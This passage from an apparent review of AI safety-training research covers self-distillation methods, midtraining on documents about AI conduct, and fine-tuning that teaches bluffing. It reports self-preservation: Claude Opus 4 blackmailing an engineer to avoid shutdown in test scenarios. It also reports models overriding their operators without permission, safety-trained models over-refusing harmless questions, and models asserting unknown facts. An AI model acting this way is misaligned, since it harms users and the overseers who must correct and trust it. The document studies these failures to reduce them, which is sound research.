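Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found two weaknesses in this method. First, the longer the student has been complying with a harmful request, the less often the teacher can turn the response back to safety. Second, about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the KL divergence between teacher and student, but most of those tokens are punctuation, common words or topic-specific wording. Training Qwen3 1.7B on only one of these kinds of token still raised its share of safe responses from 54% to between 76% and 79%. But training only on tokens where the teacher starts to question the request raised it to 89%, with fewer tokens.

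Their method, also called EOPSA, limits responses to 128 tokens until the teacher can rescue at least 75% of longer ones. It then trains only on tokens where the teacher turns towards refusing, questions the request's purpose or names a danger. These are about 2% of the total. They tested it against other methods, with all figures in percent:

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B: safe | Wrongly refused | Reasoning | R1-distilled 7B: safe | Wrongly refused | Reasoning |
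|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 0 | 62.8 | 45 | 1 | 66.7 |
| STAR-1 | 88 | 23 | 57.3 | 92 | 29 | 66.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 79 | 3 | 60.3 | 70 | 4 | 64.8 |
| GRPO | 84 | 13 | 60.0 | 85 | 8 | 65.7 |
| Self-distillation | 83 | 7 | 60.5 | 76 | 5 | 66.1 |
| EOPSA | 91 | 6 | 61.7 | 96 | 15 | 66.7 |

On the R1-distilled model, STAR-1 preserved reasoning better than ThinkSafe did. This may still be consistent with the data-model gap, because R1 wrote STAR-1's text, which should therefore be familiar to a model distilled from R1. Ordinary self-distillation lowered the Qwen3 model's reasoning score by more than 2 points even though the student wrote all of its own text, so familiar text reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing the tokens more carefully seems to help, but the differences in reasoning are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

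### What the safety tests leave out

A model can score well on many of these tests by refusing everything. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often models trained on STAR-1 refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B answered every harmless question on a test called XSTest before safety training, but only about half after training on STAR-1. Training on only ten STAR-1 examples raised the model's safety score from 38% to 98%, but it then answered only 30% of the harmless questions. The ten examples taught it a phrase for refusing, but probably not how to judge when to use it.

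Automated judges add their own errors. Seanie Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3 both to select ThinkSafe's training data and to grade its harmful responses, so any blind spot in the classifier would affect both. Scores were similar when a different classifier selected the data, but Llama-Guard-3 still graded the responses. Results can also differ sharply between judges and test sets. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B was 98% safe on three tests, but on a fourth, with a different judge, 40% of its answers were harmful. Definitions of a harmful request vary too, and one of Huang and colleagues' examples asks for a Spanish swear word.

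Most of the tests used single requests to models with at most 32 billion parameters. ThinkSafe's evaluation included no long conversations or tasks requiring tools, and Jia and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat a particular model's training.

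## Does good conduct learned from demonstrations hold in new situations?

Most safety tests give a model a single harmful request, but an agent working through a company's email may come across a chance to do harm that nobody asked for. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers, including its own Claude Opus 4, into fictional scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

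In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame gaps in the safety training, which makes this a case of prompt shift. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools. The researchers argue that when the training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining, partly from science fiction. This explanation fits the finding that, in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

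### Right actions and the reasons for them

The obvious remedy is to demonstrate good behaviour in similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of these, including some that gave the model a chance to sabotage a competing AI. They had the model respond and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. For a second dataset, they added an instruction to the prompt, such as to think carefully and act openly, and removed it before training, much as ThinkSafe does. The model took the right action in both datasets, but in the second it explained more of its ethical reasoning.

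They also built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The next table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after SFT on each dataset, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good responses to similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
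| Good responses with ethical deliberation | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset may have had little effect because it was too similar to what the model already wrote. If the model resisted temptation in 78% of the training scenarios, the KL divergence between its filtered responses and its original behaviour is log(1/0.78), or 0.25. Perfect learning would then lower the loss by only 0.25 per transcript of about 3,000 tokens, which is small compared with the random variation in wording. Training on a model's own text can preserve its bad habits as well as its skills.

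The advice dataset worked as well as the largest set of scenarios with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though it looked much less like the tests. It worked because of how the answers were written, not because of their subject. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

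Training on similar scenarios also did not improve the model's conduct in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Those experiments count against narrow demonstrations but not against SFT, because the model also learned from the advice through SFT.

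The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning (RL), although the test was favourable. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model, then gave each the same RL. The versions that behaved better beforehand kept their lead. But all three of the better versions had first trained on documents about the constitution, so the experiment doesn't show how well an improvement from demonstrations alone would have lasted. The RL also targeted harmlessness, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in RL tasks that encourage cheating.

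Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for failures in new scenarios and found that recent Claude models still sometimes overrode their operators without permission, though the models told the operators what they had done.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports similar benefits from training Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice with SFT. The training improved conduct on all four tests, each of which differed from the training data in at least one important way. One test had the model act as a therapist to a client with delusions, and another put it under pressure to break rules while using tools. A form of preference optimization sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but not consistently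 enough to justify the extra effort.

Google DeepMind also found that individually reasonable demonstrations can together teach the wrong rule. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the researchers wrote examples in which a vague question led to a request for more detail. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because the dataset contained too few examples of questions it should simply answer.

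### Documents before demonstrations

Alignment midtraining tries to influence what a model infers from its demonstrations. Before SFT, developers continue pretraining the model on documents about how an AI should behave, such as invented articles, reports and stories. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but these documents describe good conduct, whereas demonstrations have the model act it out.

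In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to loyalty to America. They then used SFT to train both models on identical chats, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. Afterwards, the first model favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

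Chloe Li and colleagues also tested the method on scenarios in which an email agent finds out that it may be replaced. Midtraining followed by SFT on simple conversations lowered misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, SFT on conversations that included reasoning lowered it to 48% and 14%, respectively. Midtraining alone also did much worse than the combination. But with up to 80,000 demonstrations, SFT with reasoning nearly matched the combination in Qwen3-32B, so for that model midtraining mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

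Explaining the rules also helped. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found large effects from pretraining documents alone. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text in which about 1% was stories and articles about an AI that faces a tempting choice and acts well. On questions with one good and one bad option, adding these documents reduced how often the models chose the bad one from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. A large difference remained after SFT and DPO.

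OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker results from the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini. It compares three versions of the model: one trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, one trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and one trained on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

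The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though with smaller differences. The two midtrained versions mostly scored about the same on more varied chat tests, and neither did worse than the version without midtraining. On one of these tests, documents about badly behaved AIs led to better conduct than documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply have made alignment more salient to the model. The averages did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent.

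The missing demonstrations are a better explanation for this failure than a lack of reasons, because the documents give the AI's reasons for rejecting the other option. OpenAI left out all safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and documents without demonstrations also did little in Chloe Li and colleagues' experiments. The type of RL may matter too, since OpenAI rewarded success at reasoning tasks and Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour.

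### Demonstrations that fit two motives

The cheese chats are consistent with more than one set of values, and so are real demonstrations of good conduct. A model that behaves well in every training example might care about honesty or might just do whatever looks good in a chat. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied this ambiguity with an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. The model could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out work by skill, recent workload and several tie-breaking rules.

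They first trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents that favoured one of the two motives. SFT followed, on 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. Then they tested the model on voyages where the two motives called for different crews. The figures are the share of choices that matched the motive in the documents:

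| Motive in the documents | All demonstrations fit both motives | 2% fit only the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Replacing 164 demonstrations undid most of the effect of the documents. A model that follows the charter and a model that seeks profit have the same loss on the other 8,028 demonstrations, so only the 164 can distinguish the two motives. The profit motive was more robust than the charter motive, perhaps because choosing the cheapest crew is a simpler rule and was already familiar from pretraining.

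The change would be hard to detect by talking to the model. When asked about the charter, the model that had switched to pursuing profit described and endorsed it about as often as the model that still followed it.

Even with the documents, models also often broke rules that no demonstration covered. In another experiment, the demonstrations used five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In a test with an invented version of Python, SFT on some of the rules made models less likely to follow the rest.

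On-policy training did no better than SFT when Baines and colleagues compared the two on a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, using only voyages that fit both motives. With SFT, the charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points over a model that had trained on unrelated documents. With RL and no thinking, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. When the model could think, the documents had some effect before RL, and RL slightly weakened it. In its traces, the model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew.

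On-policy methods train a model on its own responses, but the prompts still come from the training set, so these methods don't address prompt shift on their own. A reward that fits two motives can't separate them any better than a demonstration can. It may even favour the easier one, because a model that tries to apply the charter internally will make more mistakes than one that looks for the lowest price. These experiments used artificial settings and mostly a single run per condition, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

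### Learning to bluff

Factual questions create a similar ambiguity. Suppose a demonstrator correctly names the capital of France and the birthplace of an obscure chemist, but the student knows only the capital. To the student, naming the capital fits both "say what you know" and "say something that sounds right", while naming the birthplace fits only the second rule. Enough demonstrations of facts the student doesn't know could teach it to assert things without knowing them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, credit this argument to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who made it in 2023.

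Rewards can in principle teach the difference, because they depend on whether the student's own answer is right. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1+c). But if wrong answers also score 0, then c is 0 and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so reinforcement learning can teach bluffing too.

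*PRISM* (2026) describes controlled experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which models made more false statements as they learned unfamiliar facts through fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues repeated this with a small Qwen model, using 8,000 familiar facts and 8,000 unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on other facts that were familiar from the start peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unfamiliar ones. Training only on familiar facts gave 96% accuracy.

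Kaplan and colleagues don't think bluffing is the main cause of the damage. In a further experiment, they taught models made-up facts about places whose names were either realistic or random strings of characters. If the damage came from models learning to answer whether or not they knew the answer, the type of name should make no difference. But facts about places with realistic names caused forgetting that grew steeply with the number of facts, while a million facts about places with random names caused almost none. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Penalizing drift from an earlier version of the model reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2.

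This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't settle the question of bluffing. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning, whereas the bluffing argument is about questions the model could never answer.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing it. They took 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and split each response into separate claims. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each one twice. The base model couldn't consistently recall about a fifth of the factual claims. The researchers rewrote the responses without those claims, or replaced a response with a refusal if too little remained.

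They then asked the fine-tuned models for 500 short biographies:

| Training responses | Share of claims that were true | Number of true claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Base model's own | 34% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Base model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 42% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Original, without unknown claims | 56% | 2,561 | 252 |

Removing the unknown claims made the model much more reliable, but the model also refused half the requests and made only half as many true statements. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary SFT model had made things up, which suggests that the new model had learned something about the limits of its knowledge. Some of the effect could come from the refusals added to the training data, but Becker and colleagues report that they also reproduced the effect by changing only the share of known claims.

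Training on the base model's own responses didn't help, because base models also hallucinate. Text close to the model's own writing can therefore still contain claims that the model's knowledge doesn't support.

Bluffing might affect reasoning too, although neither study tested this. A strong teacher can write "84 − 36 = 48" without showing any working. A student that can't subtract reliably in one step may learn from this example only to put a plausible number after the equals sign.

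### Can a student surpass its demonstrator?

The most general objection to demonstrations is that nobody can demonstrate what they can't do, so even a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would share the teacher's failings. *A Brief Overview* (2026), an introduction to self-distillation, lists this as one of two main limitations of SFT, alongside exposure bias.

But developers don't have to use everything a demonstrator writes. If a model solves a problem in only one attempt out of 50, developers can still train on only correct demonstrations, as long as someone can recognize the correct solution. The limit then depends on how well someone can judge the work, which is sometimes easier than doing it.

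Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test runs, yet it wrote the advice dataset that reduced its own rate to about 1%. With the relevant part of the constitution in front of it, the model could evidently produce better answers than it normally would. Google DeepMind likewise recommends saving the most expensive models for critique and rewriting, and suggests that critique may be easier than generation.

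*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* offers weaker evidence. The 2026 paper describes a teacher that overly aggressive SFT had damaged, and a student that learned from it through on-policy distillation. The student scored higher than the teacher on all three tests:

| Model | GSM-8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 44.8% | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Damaged teacher | 42.0% | 36.4% | 24.5% |
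| Student | 46.6% | 43.0% | 27.5% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The student beat the undamaged model only on GSM-8K, so it seems mostly to have avoided the teacher's losses rather than gained new abilities.

If judging conduct is as hard as producing it, selection and rewriting can't raise the limit, and a poor judge can make the data worse. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score responses in reinforcement learning. This worked even less well than the selection that had lowered misbehaviour to 15%. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising good conduct in these scenarios. Training on its rewards instead of demonstrations would therefore have had the same problem.
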